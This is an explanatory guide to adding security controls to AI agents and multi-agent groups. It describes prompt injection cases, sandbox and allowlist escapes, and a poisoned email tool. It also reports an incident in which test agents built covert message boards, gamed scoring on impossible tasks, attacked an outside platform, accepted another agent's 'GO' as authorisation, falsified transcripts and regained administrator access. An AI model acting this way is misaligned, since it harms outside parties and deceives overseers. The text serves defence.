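The *maximum completed effect*, a concept from OpenAI's guide, helps in choosing which actions need approval. It is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. The customer-service agent can refund up to $200 at a time, but with no limit on the number of refunds, its maximum completed effect could be many thousands of dollars. If the payment system stops refunds at $5,000 a day until a person approves more, the maximum completed effect is $5,000 a day, and the person has to review refunds only on unusual days.

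Reviewers should approve an action's effect rather than the tool it uses. OpenAI recommends showing them what will change, which resource it affects and where any data will go. "Send 4,000 customer records to this address" is easier to judge than "use the email tool". Approval also has to come early enough. If a reviewer blocks an email after the agent has read sensitive records, the agent may still be able to disclose them another way.

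Logs should link each action to the person who started the task, the agent, any approval and the result. They help people reconstruct an incident but may not reveal that one has happened. Anthropic points out that after a poisoned document has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Some of Anthropic's customers found that their usual security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork. Administrators could retrieve event logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

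Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and cancelling a credential doesn't halt work already under way. If an administrator stops the customer-service agent at 10:00, a payment token might remain valid until 10:15, and the courier might still carry out a booking it received at 9:59. A drill should therefore measure the time from the stop command until the last effect ends. OpenAI recommends such drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, with a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data as test cases.

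### What tests of injection defences have found

Researchers usually test a defence by hiding instructions in the data an agent reads, then measuring how often the agent follows those instructions and how much of its ordinary work it still completes. They need both measures because an agent that refused every request would resist these attacks but do no useful work. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, measures both in simulated tasks such as managing email, banking and booking travel. The models in its first results are long out of date, but later researchers have used it as a common test.

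In January 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute published agent-hijacking tests based on AgentDojo. Attacks newly developed for the model being tested succeeded far more often than the benchmark's original ones, and repeating an attack further raised its chance of success. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from later that year, reports that attacks adapted to each defence defeated most of the published defences tested, though many of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the testers knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

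Another approach is to design the agent so that untrusted text can't determine its actions. In CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, one model turns the user's request alone into a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads documents and extracts facts such as a date. Ordinary software runs the program and checks where each piece of data may go. A malicious email could supply a false date, but it couldn't add a step that forwards the mailbox.

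*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also from 2025, collects simpler designs, such as fixing the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. These designs make the agent less flexible. For example, an agent with a fixed plan can't follow instructions in a ticket, because it would have to read the ticket before making the plan. CaMeL also completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, argue that separating data from control handles an injection in a single step but not an attack that persists over many steps.

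These designs are mostly enforced controls, so they belong near the front of the order, alongside separation. They suit a new agent better than an existing one, because adding them later can mean rebuilding the agent.

Model-based defences have also improved. The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition in which people attacked agents, and it built a benchmark from the successful attacks. On that benchmark, Anthropic reports, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If attempts at 0.1% each were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

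1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 9.5%.

The measured figure is somewhat lower, but the comparison is rough because 0.1% is rounded. This is a strong result, though it comes from the company that sells the model. An attacker who made 100 attempts on each of 1,000 similar agents could still expect to take over 50 or 60 of them. Anthropic's auto mode, which approves safer actions without asking the user, misses about 17% of cases in which the agent goes further than it should.

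Such figures are hard to combine into a ranking of defences. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that attacked real agents and released code or data, along with 11 benchmarks, ten of them associated with those studies. Few tests involved attackers who adapted to a defence, and the studies measured success in different ways. Most of the evidence concerned single agents and attacks through prompts, memory or tools. Baek and colleagues add that these gaps describe their selection, not all research.

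A classifier is a poor control to rely on against the worst losses because its error rate can change with new attacks or a new model. Another reason to add anomaly detection late is that it needs a record of normal refund patterns before it can detect unusual ones.

### Assistants inside bought products

The company can't follow the same order for its office assistant, because the supplier controls the model, the sandbox and most of the logs. The company controls the settings and the data, so it should begin there. OpenAI's guide divides responsibility similarly. When a provider runs the agent, the customer still decides who may use it, which data and applications it may reach, and which actions need approval.

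An administrator can start by switching off connections nobody needs and checking which files the assistant can open. Many companies have old folders that every employee can read, and one of them may contain salaries. Few people would find that folder by browsing, but an assistant that searches everything will find it in seconds. Restricting access to the folder protects the salaries from curious employees as well as from prompt injection.

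The administrator should next look at what the assistant can send out or change. If it only drafts replies, a person still has to send anything an injected email gets it to write, although EchoLeak showed that one email can be enough to make an assistant leak data it can access. Some products offer finer settings. Claude Cowork, for example, can open a folder as read-only, or let the agent write files but not delete them.

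After that, the company mostly depends on the supplier. It can ask what the logs contain, how the supplier tests against injection and how quickly it can cut off access. It is best to ask before the purchase, when the company still has some bargaining power.

### Coding agents and the Cursor flaw

A coding agent's first controls should be a sandbox and protection for the repository, where the team keeps its code. The invented company should cancel the production key before adding either. Because a coding agent has a shell, a list of permitted commands is a poor guide to what it can do. A flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, showed how such a list can fail.

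Cursor's users can keep an *allowlist* of commands that the agent may run without asking. NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* explains that in versions before 2.3, some commands built into the shell could run even if they weren't on the list and the user hadn't approved them. An attacker whose text reached the agent could use them to change settings that trusted commands rely on. Approving a harmless command might then run the attacker's code. The flaw has a high severity score, 7.2 out of 10.

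According to Docker, Pillar Security reported the problem in August 2025, the fix arrived in January 2026, and the attack worked even with an empty allowlist. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) includes a CISA assessment from the day of publication that lists no exploitation. The flaw therefore shows how a control can fail but is not evidence of actual losses.

Human approval wouldn't have helped much, because the request on the screen was accurate and the command was normally safe. A classifier might have noticed the malicious text or might not. The sandbox is the step that would have limited the damage most. Docker explains that the attacker's code would still have run inside its sandbox, but it wouldn't have found the developer's private login key there, and it could have contacted only permitted addresses. It might still have used the key through a connection the sandbox provides for ordinary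 work, so the network rules have to cover that too. (Docker sells these sandboxes, but it is fairly open about what they don't stop.)

The allowlist was an enforced control, but it checked only a command's name, which doesn't determine what the command will do. Following OpenAI's advice to place a control as close as possible to the effect it limits would have meant controlling access to files and the network instead. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* similarly explains that even commands that seem harmless could give an agent more permission than intended, and that Cursor chose to build a sandbox instead of a very detailed allowlist.

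Files that an agent writes inside a sandbox can still cause harm outside it. Git, which most teams use to track code changes, can automatically run small scripts called hooks. If a sandboxed agent alters a hook, Git may later run it outside the sandbox. Docker reports that Pillar found escapes of this general kind in four coding agents in July, each involving a file that a tool outside the sandbox later trusted. Cursor's sandbox blocks changes to Git hooks and editor settings, and the code editor Zed doesn't let its agent even request write access to Git's folder.

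The repository also needs its own rules. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and text in the repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes and let the agent propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. The agent may still waste time on a bad proposal, but the proposal won't reach customers.

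With these limits in place, the company can give the coding agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, then require approval for new packages and for anything that affects production. Identity comes later than in the default order because separating the agent from developers' accounts may take weeks, while a sandbox may already be a setting in the editor. That setting still has to be turned on, and *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that about a third of requests on supported systems ran in Cursor's sandbox in February 2026.

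### Outside tools and the postmark-mcp server

Now suppose the company lets its customer-service agent send order confirmations through a third-party email tool. The most urgent question is whether the company can trust that tool, and whether the tool will later change.

The postmark-mcp package was a tool of this kind. Lotfi and Karim report that it worked properly for fifteen releases before its publisher added one line of code that silently copied every outgoing email to an attacker. It reached hundreds of organisations before its removal. Help Net Security calls it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

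Most controls in the default order would have done little to stop the tool from copying emails. The tool had a legitimate reason to send email, so a network rule that allowed email might also have allowed the copies. A person approving each message would have seen the right customer and the right text, because the copying happened after the agent passed the message to the tool. A classifier for injected instructions would have found none, because the copying didn't depend on deceiving the model. Least privilege would have reduced the damage if the tool handled only order confirmations and not, say, password resets.

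*Pinning* would have helped most. Pinning a tool means installing one specific version and changing it only on purpose. Any company pinned to one of the first fifteen releases would have stayed on a clean version. Checking the tool before installation would not have been enough, because the tool was clean at that point. Someone also has to read what changed before moving to a new version, or the company will still install the malicious line later. For an agent that depends on outside tools, vetting and pinning should therefore be the first controls put in place after the company names an owner.

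Pinning would also have helped in March 2026, when attackers put compromised versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use, in a public library. They were available for three hours, and Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. A company that didn't update that day would have avoided the compromised versions. But a pinned tool doesn't get security fixes either, so its owner needs a routine for checking updates quickly.

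A company can pin the version of a piece of software only if it installs the software itself. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the operator can change its behaviour after the company has approved it. For example, a tool that could only read calendars when it was approved may later be able to send invitations. Anthropic recommends treating tools from outside a reviewed directory as untrusted and trying them first with fake data. OpenAI suggests keeping a register of approved tools that lists the owner and expected effect of each, and blocking any new action until the owner has reviewed it.

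A tool that passes every security check can still deliver malicious content, such as when a connector to a code-hosting site loads a document that contains a prompt injection. So after vetting, the company should return to the default order of controls and apply the same limits to what the agent can do with a tool's output. For the email tool, it could have its own mail system accept only one recipient per confirmation and check that the address matches the order. That might have blocked the copies too, if the mail passed through the company's system.

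### When people approve by habit

Human approval adds little security if people stop reading the requests, as the procurement manager might on a busy morning. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests, and reports that they paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Haugland describes the same problem at Cursor and adds that it gets worse when an engineer switches between several agents.

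The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if that share were safe and useful. Judging the reviewers would require knowing how many harmful requests they approved, which click telemetry doesn't show. Still, two companies that could see how people used their products both concluded that attention was falling, and worked hard to reduce the number of requests.

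In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, and Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which sandbox is better. If a developer gets 100 requests a day, an 84% reduction leaves 16, which is few enough to read. That smaller number is the main reason to build the sandbox before relying on approvals.

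Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent run without individual approvals about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often. This way of supervising may be sensible for someone who understands the commands and is watching, but it doesn't protect against an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

Who approves an action also matters. Anthropic didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it gave Claude Cowork a fixed boundary instead. Similarly, customer-service staff can tell whether a customer deserves a refund, but they shouldn't have to decide whether a database query is safe.

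Human approval remains useful for rare, serious actions that the reviewer understands. For other actions, a rule enforced by software is usually better. Meta says its own rule can fail when, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning.

### When limits get in the way of the work

An agent that can't open the files it needs or reach the network may be safe but not useful. Haugland writes that many ordinary commands, even those for building or testing a program, need unexpected privileges, so a simple sandbox would break them. Cursor's agents at first kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. They recovered much better after Cursor's engineers changed the error messages to include the restriction and, in some cases, a suggestion to request permission.

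Anthropic had a different problem with Claude Cowork, which originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine and was unusable if the machine failed to start. The engineers moved the part that plans and talks to the user outside the machine and kept code execution inside. The agent could then help fix the fault, and Anthropic judged the effect on security to be small. At both companies, much of the lost usefulness came from the first design rather than from having a boundary.

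A sandbox can also save time. Suppose a developer gets 100 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each. Cutting the requests by 84% saves 14 minutes a day, or 280 minutes in a month of 20 working days. If the sandbox blocks ten legitimate tasks a month and each takes 20 minutes to sort out, the developer loses 200 of those minutes and saves 80 overall. With 20 blocked tasks, the developer would lose 120 minutes overall and might look for a way to switch the sandbox off. The team should count blocked tasks during a trial and adjust the rules before making them compulsory.

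A team can adjust network rules the same way. Cursor lets a company choose between its own list of permitted addresses, that list plus Cursor's defaults, and unrestricted access. Administrators can enforce a policy for everyone. A team could begin with a short list and add an address when a task needs it. OpenAI likewise suggests starting with a narrow purpose and adding access as evidence grows that the limits work.

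Some agents do lose their purpose under Meta's rule, which Meta accepts is a poor fit for background work where stopping for a person would be disruptive or ineffective. An agent that reads strangers' emails overnight, consults confidential contracts and replies on the company's behalf needs all three properties, even in a sandbox. The company could have the agent draft replies overnight and an employee send them in the morning. If the replies can't wait, the company has to decide whether the work is worth the loss it would suffer if an attacker took control of the agent.

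## Adding controls when several agents work together

Each agent in a group needs the controls it would need alone, but the connections between agents need protection too. In the invented company's procurement workflow, suppose a supplier's web page falsely lists a new bank account for the supplier. The agent that collects quotes copies the account details into notes shared with the agents that check stock and place orders. A week later, the ordering agent reads the notes and puts the new account on a purchase order. A filter on the web pages the ordering agent reads would have missed the false details, because that agent never opened the supplier's page.

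The false claim reached the ordering agent because one agent's output became another's input, and it stayed in the shared notes for a week. This let the claim influence payments, even though the quotes agent has no permission to pay anyone. Mistakes can spread the same way without an attacker. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an agent that extracts the wrong customer number from a conversation and passes it to a second agent, which assumes the number is right and looks up the wrong person's account.

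### Who creates the agents and who runs them

The procurement workflow has an *orchestrator*, a program or agent that decides which agent acts next. The company knows all the agents in advance and can check their messages in one place. But if the orchestrator is a language model, it bases its decisions on the other agents' reports, so an attacker who can influence those reports may be able to direct the whole group.

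Some agents create others. When asked to update a large program, the coding agent might start ten helpers and give each one a file. These helpers may exist for only two minutes, so they will never appear in a monthly inventory. Each may also inherit all of its creator's permissions unless software prevents it.

The company has the least control when its agents deal with another organisation's, for example when its buying agent negotiates with a supplier's selling agent. Many such agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that began at Google and has been adopted by more than 150 organisations. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues explain that an agent using A2A finds another through its "Agent Card", sends it a task and uses the result without seeing the other agent's model, memory or tools. A2A doesn't verify that the agent can do what is listed on its card. The company can't limit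 or stop the supplier's agent, so it has to protect itself by controlling what it accepts and sends.

### The order for a group

| Added control | Why it comes here | When to bring it forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An identity for each agent | Nobody can limit, trace or cut off one member of a group that shares an account | It is already first |
| 2. Delegated permissions that can only shrink | They limit the damage however an attacker deceives the agent | It is already early |
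| 3. Authenticated messages | They stop outsiders from posing as members | Alongside identity, if agents belong to different organisations |
| 4. Isolation of memory and channels | It reduces how many agents one compromise can reach | Ahead of authenticated messages, if the agents should work independently |
| 5. Limits on number, depth and spending | They contain loops and runaway creation | At the start, if agents can create others |
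| 6. Tracing across agents | It depends on identities and explains failures more than it prevents them | When a person approves the result of several agents' work |
| 7. A stop mechanism for the whole group | A precise stop depends on identities and traces | A crude version, such as disabling every account, belongs on the first day |

This order is inferred from how the controls depend on each other and from the evidence below. NIST's planned overlay for multi-agent systems may eventually give companies a more official starting point.

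### Permissions along a chain

If the three procurement agents each have their own account, an administrator can cut off the quotes agent without interrupting stock checks. When one agent creates another, software has to issue the new agent's identity immediately and record which agent requested it.

When one agent delegates work to another, it should be able to pass on some or all of its permissions but never add to them. If *P*<sub>k</sub> is the set of permissions at step *k* of the chain, the rule is

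*P*<sub>k+1</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>k</sub>.

If an agent that can read 20 files gives a helper access to three of them, the helper can give its own helper access only to those three. A helper's credential should also expire no later than that of the agent that created it.

Spending limits need more care, because an agent can follow the rule that no helper gets more than its creator and still multiply its budget. If an agent with a $1,000 limit gives each of ten helpers a $1,000 limit, the helpers can spend $10,000 together. The agent has to divide its limit among the helpers instead of copying it.

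Shrinking permissions doesn't fully protect an agent that has strong permissions of its own and acts on a weaker agent's request. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. The quotes agent can't change a supplier's bank account, but it might get the ordering agent to do so. One answer is for the payment system to allow only what every agent in the chain may do:

*P*<sub>effective</sub> = *P*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *P*<sub>n</sub>.

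The payment system refuses the request because the quotes agent is in the chain and isn't allowed to change bank details. This works only if the payment system has a record of the whole chain. Lotfi and colleagues point out that A2A doesn't pass this information along, so each agent can identify only the agent that called it directly.

Suitable standards already exist. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange lets a credential carry a signed record of who delegated to whom. Other standards tie a credential to one receiving service, or to a secret key that its rightful holder keeps, so a thief can't use a copy elsewhere. But agent protocols treat these measures as optional, according to Lotfi and colleagues. A company can require them between its own agents but has to agree on them with each supplier.

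### What a signed message proves

To authenticate a message, the sender's software usually adds a digital signature, which lets the receiver check who sent the message and whether anyone altered it. If the message includes a time or serial number, the receiver can also reject an old message that an attacker resends. These checks would stop a stranger from posing as the supplier's selling agent and accepting an order at a false price.

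A signature doesn't show that the message is true or that the sender is still following its instructions. If an attacker has taken control of the quotes agent through text injected into a web page, the agent's software still signs the attacker's messages with the correct key. The ordering agent finds the signature valid and, if it treats signed messages as safe, may trust the message more than it would have trusted the web page.

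In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested attacks on systems whose agents were all genuine. The attacks targeted the status reports and error messages that agents use to coordinate. An agent would read a malicious page or file and report its contents as though they described an ordinary technical problem, and the orchestrator would then direct another agent to run the attacker's code. The researchers intercepted the code before it ran and counted how often the system would have run it.

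The tests covered three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with OpenAI and Google models from 2024, with ten runs of each variant. Attacks using a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the orchestrator. These averages are rough, because for AutoGen and MetaGPT they are lower than the plain means of the results for each model. The attack succeeded in every run against one combination of model and orchestrator. Older prompt injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time.

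The GPT-4o results show why testing each agent's refusals isn't enough. Systems built on GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user directly asked them to, but they did so in 58% to 90% of runs when the request came through a web page and passed from agent to agent. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent added warnings that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run it.

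Triedman and colleagues didn't test any defences. They also didn't compare the groups with a single agent that had the same tools, so their figures don't show how much of the danger comes from having several agents. The rates may be very different for current models, and there is little newer work to compare them with. Baek and colleagues list complex multi-agent threats among the least covered in the studies they selected.

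### When one compromise causes more than one

A compromised agent can pass the attacker's instructions on to other agents. Triedman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which instructions that copied themselves from agent to agent led groups of agents built on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. How far such an attack spreads depends on how many others each compromised agent contacts and how often its messages compromise them.

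If each compromised agent messages three others, and each message succeeds with probability 0.5, one compromise causes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 more on average. Each of those causes another 1.5, so the attack grows. If a filter lowers the probability to 0.3, the average falls to 0.9, and the attack eventually dies out. The expected number of new compromises in round *n* is *R*<sup>n</sup>, where *R* is this average.

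| Agents each one messages | Chance that a message succeeds | *R* | Expected new compromises in round 10 | Expected total after round 10, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 58 | 171 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the company has removed two-thirds of the connections between agents and uses no filter. This gives more protection than the filter does, and an attacker can't get around it by rewording a message. A company therefore has good reason to work out which agents need to communicate before it buys software to inspect their messages.

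The calculation assumes that every message goes to an agent that isn't yet compromised, that each compromised agent sends its messages only once, that all messages are equally likely to succeed, and that nobody intervenes. In a group of 20 agents, the attack would soon run out of new targets. The figures are averages. Even when *R* is 1.5, there is about a 24% chance that the attack dies out by itself. And when *R* is 0.9, an attack compromises ten agents on average before it dies out, and one of them might have access to something valuable.

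Many agents in a company run the same model, so the least realistic assumption is that the messages succeed or fail independently. In the extreme case, a text works either on every agent or on none. If 30% of texts work on every agent, seven attacks out of ten fail. In the other three, every message succeeds and the number of new compromises triples each round, although the average success rate is still 0.3. A filter that performs well on average may therefore do nothing to slow the spread of a text that gets past it.

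### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart found a way to communicate and attacked another company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the scoring program.

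The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but the sandboxes could all reach one internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many agents used the same credential for this service, and in May some began leaving notes for each other there. In early July, OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and removed the shared credential from new work. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new message board using a different feature of the same service. METR notes that they needed only the basic permissions for installing packages.

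Removing the shared credential was sensible, but it didn't isolate the agents. Signed messages wouldn't have isolated them either, because signatures protect an approved channel and these agents created their own channel. If agents should work independently, isolation has to come directly after identity and narrow permissions. A team can list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including caches, logs, support tickets and file names, then have one agent leave a harmless mark in each place and check whether another can find it.

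The procurement agents need to communicate, so the company can't separate them completely, but it can let the quotes agent pass on only prices, quantities and delivery dates, in fixed fields. The ordering agent would take bank details from the contracts system, which the quotes agent can't change. Each agent should also have its own memory unless there is a reason to share it. Lotfi and colleagues cite AgentPoison, an attack that planted a hidden trigger by altering less than 0.1% of an agent's memory or knowledge base. They add that in A2A, any authenticated agent that obtains a shared conversation's identifier may be able to read the conversation's history or poison later tasks.

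The incident also shows why an agent needs to know what another agent may authorise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A signature would have confirmed who posted the message, but that agent had no right to approve anything. Companies need software that enforces a list of who can authorise which actions. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This can lower the chance that such a message succeeds, but it is still a model-based control.

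Unlike agents in ordinary business use, those in OpenAI's test ran with reduced safeguards, worked for an unusually long time and were assigned to break into software. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they used the software and instructions from its ChatGPT product. That result comes from the company whose models caused the incident, and METR's investigation didn't cover how well the safeguards worked. The incident shows that agents can find a channel nobody designed, even after engineers have closed an earlier one, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its procurement agents are to behave this way.

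Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt that better isolation and other security controls alone will prevent incidents like the one in July as agents become more capable. This is a serious concern because the agents in July exploited previously unknown flaws. OpenAI recommends several controls for each security goal, because any one of them may fail. These controls have to be independent of each other. In the July incident, one package service gave the agents both a message board and a route to the internet.

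### Limits that belong to the task

A limit on each agent does little to limit total activity if agents can create more agents. Suppose the coding agent may start three helpers, each helper may start three more, and so on for four generations. The total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. If each may make 50 tool calls, a single request can lead to 6,050 calls. Stopping after two generations reduces this to 13 agents and 650 calls.

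It is safer to give the whole task one allowance that every agent draws from, for example 20 agents, 500 tool calls and $30. Software outside the agents should track usage and refuse to start another agent when the allowance runs out. The allowance also limits feedback loops between agents. Lotfi and colleagues warn that these loops can use up a shared budget even though each agent's actions look legitimate.

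A low limit may interrupt useful work. If the coding agent needs 25 helpers for a large update, a person can raise the limit for that task.

### Tracing and stopping the whole group

Software can make a failure traceable across agents by giving each task a number and attaching it to every message, tool call and new agent. When the false bank account appears on an order, an investigator can follow the number back to the notes and from there to the supplier's web page. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly concludes from the Hugging Face incident that a monitoring system has to examine the whole sequence of actions, because installing a package, looking up a credential and sending an external request may each look ordinary.

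The people who approve actions need this view too. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval screen that shows only one agent's general intention and hides the payments and database changes that other agents will carry out. When the procurement manager is asked to "Approve order for 500 units", she or he should also see where the price and bank details came from.

The records have to be stored where the agents can't alter them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, with some entries showing a different command or result from the real one. The changes it found were small tests, but METR couldn't rule out others that were harder to detect. Reading the records was also a large job, and METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI to have AI models help.

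Operators need a way to stop every agent in a group at once, because any still running can continue the task or pass instructions to new ones. Staff must also be willing to stop them. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to the message board and the unusual network activity, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false.

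A deadline is better than leaving the decision open, but an attack can spread far in 30 minutes. In the earlier example with *R* at 1.5, one-minute rounds would produce 58 new compromises in the tenth minute and more than 190,000 in the thirtieth, if there were that many agents to reach. Limits on the number of agents and their connections have to hold while people decide. For clear signs of danger, such as an agent creating an administrator account, software should pause the group first and then call someone.

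Stopping the agents doesn't remove what they have left behind. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. After halting a group of agents, the company should therefore cancel their credentials, delete any accounts they created and clear their shared memory before restarting them. If another organisation's agent is involved, the company can only refuse its messages and ask the other organisation to stop it. Even then, an order that the supplier has already accepted may still arrive.

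### How much of this the frameworks cover

In a response to a NIST request for information published in March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against each of 193 threats to multi-agent systems, using a three-point scale. The threats fall into nine categories, including identity, memory poisoning and trust between agents.

OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage score, at 65.3%. The same study found that no framework reached majority coverage in any one category, so this score isn't the share of threats that OWASP fully addresses. Coverage was weakest for data leakage and *non-determinism*, which means that the same input can lead an agent to different actions. Five threats weren't covered by any framework. OWASP did best on system design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office did best on development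 and operation, so a company may need more than one source.

The exact scores are uncertain. A generative AI model produced about 1,700 candidate threats, and one professional with a certificate in agentic AI from NVIDIA did the initial review. Grouping the threats differently could change the scores, and OWASP published a new report on governing agents in June. The study also measures what frameworks discuss, so it can't show whether their advice works or which control to introduce first. It is most useful as a reminder that a company can follow the leading framework and still have security gaps between its agents.

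### Before the first group or after a pilot

Some of these controls are hard to add once people depend on a system. If the procurement agents start with one shared account, other programs may come to rely on it, and separating the agents later could mean changing all of those programs. Pilots also tend to last longer than planned, and temporary permissions can easily stay in place. The Hugging Face incident also supports putting controls first, since it began in a test environment and harmed an outside company. So do OWASP's red cells, which mark agents that a company can't yet govern properly.

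On the other hand, a company can't design good message rules before it knows what its agents need to tell each other. A pilot would show this and provide a record of normal behaviour for later monitoring. Many threats on a list of 193 won't apply to three agents that read public price lists. If the company had to put every control in place first, it might spend a great deal on a system it later abandons, or staff might build their own without telling anyone.

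Suppose the full set of controls for the procurement workflow costs $40,000, and half of such pilots end in cancellation. By waiting for the pilot's result, the company saves $20,000 on average. If the payment system limits the pilot to $500 of orders a day, the most it can lose on orders in 30 days is $15,000. Waiting is then worthwhile even if every order is fraudulent. But this calculation assumes that fraudulent orders are the worst thing that can happen. If one of the agents can also read confidential contracts, the possible loss is much larger than $15,000.

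The controls that enforce the pilot's limits therefore have to come first: separate identities, narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a fixed allowance and a simple way to stop everything. Signed messages, detailed tracing and finer rules for delegation can come later if the pilot has one orchestrator, stays inside the company and doesn't let agents create other agents. Once the buying agent starts dealing with a supplier's agent, the company needs authentication from the first message, or it can't know whose agent has accepted the order.

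## Checking a claimed level before giving an agent more freedom

When a pilot goes well, someone will want to loosen its limits. The manager of the procurement workflow might ask to lift the $500 daily cap and argue that the company has reached level 3 on a maturity model. Before agreeing, the company should find out whether the assessor watched the control work or only read a policy, which is much weaker evidence.

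### Five grades of evidence

Suppose the team behind the customer-service agent claims, "We can stop the agent." The evidence for that claim could be of five grades, from weakest to strongest:

| Grade | Evidence that the company can stop the agent | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A document requires a kill switch and names who may use it | Nobody has built the switch |
| Configuration | A setting lets an administrator disable the agent's account | A payment token may keep working afterwards |
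| Log of the control operating | An administrator disabled the account in March, and refunds stopped four minutes later | That was a quiet afternoon with one task running |
| Test by the owner | The team starts refunds and bookings, uses the switch and times the last effect | The team chose the cases and may have avoided hard ones |
| Independent test | An outside tester chooses the cases, such as a stop in the middle of a booking | The agent may have changed since the test |

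The grades describe how strictly someone has checked a control, so they don't replace judgement about the check itself. A careful test by the owner can be more useful than a hurried one by a consultant. A log also has the advantage over a test of coming from real work.

The claim has to be precise. AgentStripes, the maturity model from Naik and colleagues, distinguishes a limit that ends a run automatically, a way for someone outside to pause or stop a run, and an emergency stop that halts work already under way. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. To demonstrate that the automatic limit works, AgentStripes requires testing it on runs that would otherwise never end, for example because a tool always fails or the goal is impossible. These runs have to be repeated at least five times, and the limit has to end every one.

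*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that having a log means having enough evidence. A firewall log, for instance, may show that an agent made a permitted call but not what the call changed in the receiving system. In the Replit incident, records document the deletion of the database, but no single record shows an auditor what rules authorised it.

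Solozobov therefore recommends checking evidence against a specific question, one property at a time, such as who had authority or which data the agent touched. In a trial on 140 synthetic scenarios and three public incidents, the method found between 53.6% and 100% of the required properties. Solozobov says these figures show how the software behaves and are not outside validation. For the refund agent, the question might be when the last refund left after the stop command, which can't be determined from a log that records only the command.

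### How AgentStripes assigns a level

Most maturity models let the assessor decide how strong the evidence must be, although SANS caps the score of undocumented capabilities. AgentStripes, published in October 2026, makes the strength of the evidence part of the level. It rates one released version of one agent on eight levels, from 0 to 7 "stripes".

An assessor checks 40 capabilities in 12 areas, such as tool design, human oversight and security. Each gets a rating *r* from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and separately a credit *e* for the evidence: 0.50 for documentation, 0.70 for most code or configuration, 0.85 for the developer's own runs, 0.95 for a published test suite that anyone can rerun, and 1.00 for tests by the assessor or an independent party. The capability then earns

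*c* = (*r* / 3) × *e*.

The formula can favour a good description over a working mechanism. A strong approval step that exists only in the documentation scores (3/3) × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate one visible in the code scores (2/3) × 0.70 ≈ 0.47. Naik and colleagues therefore also report ratings and evidence separately.

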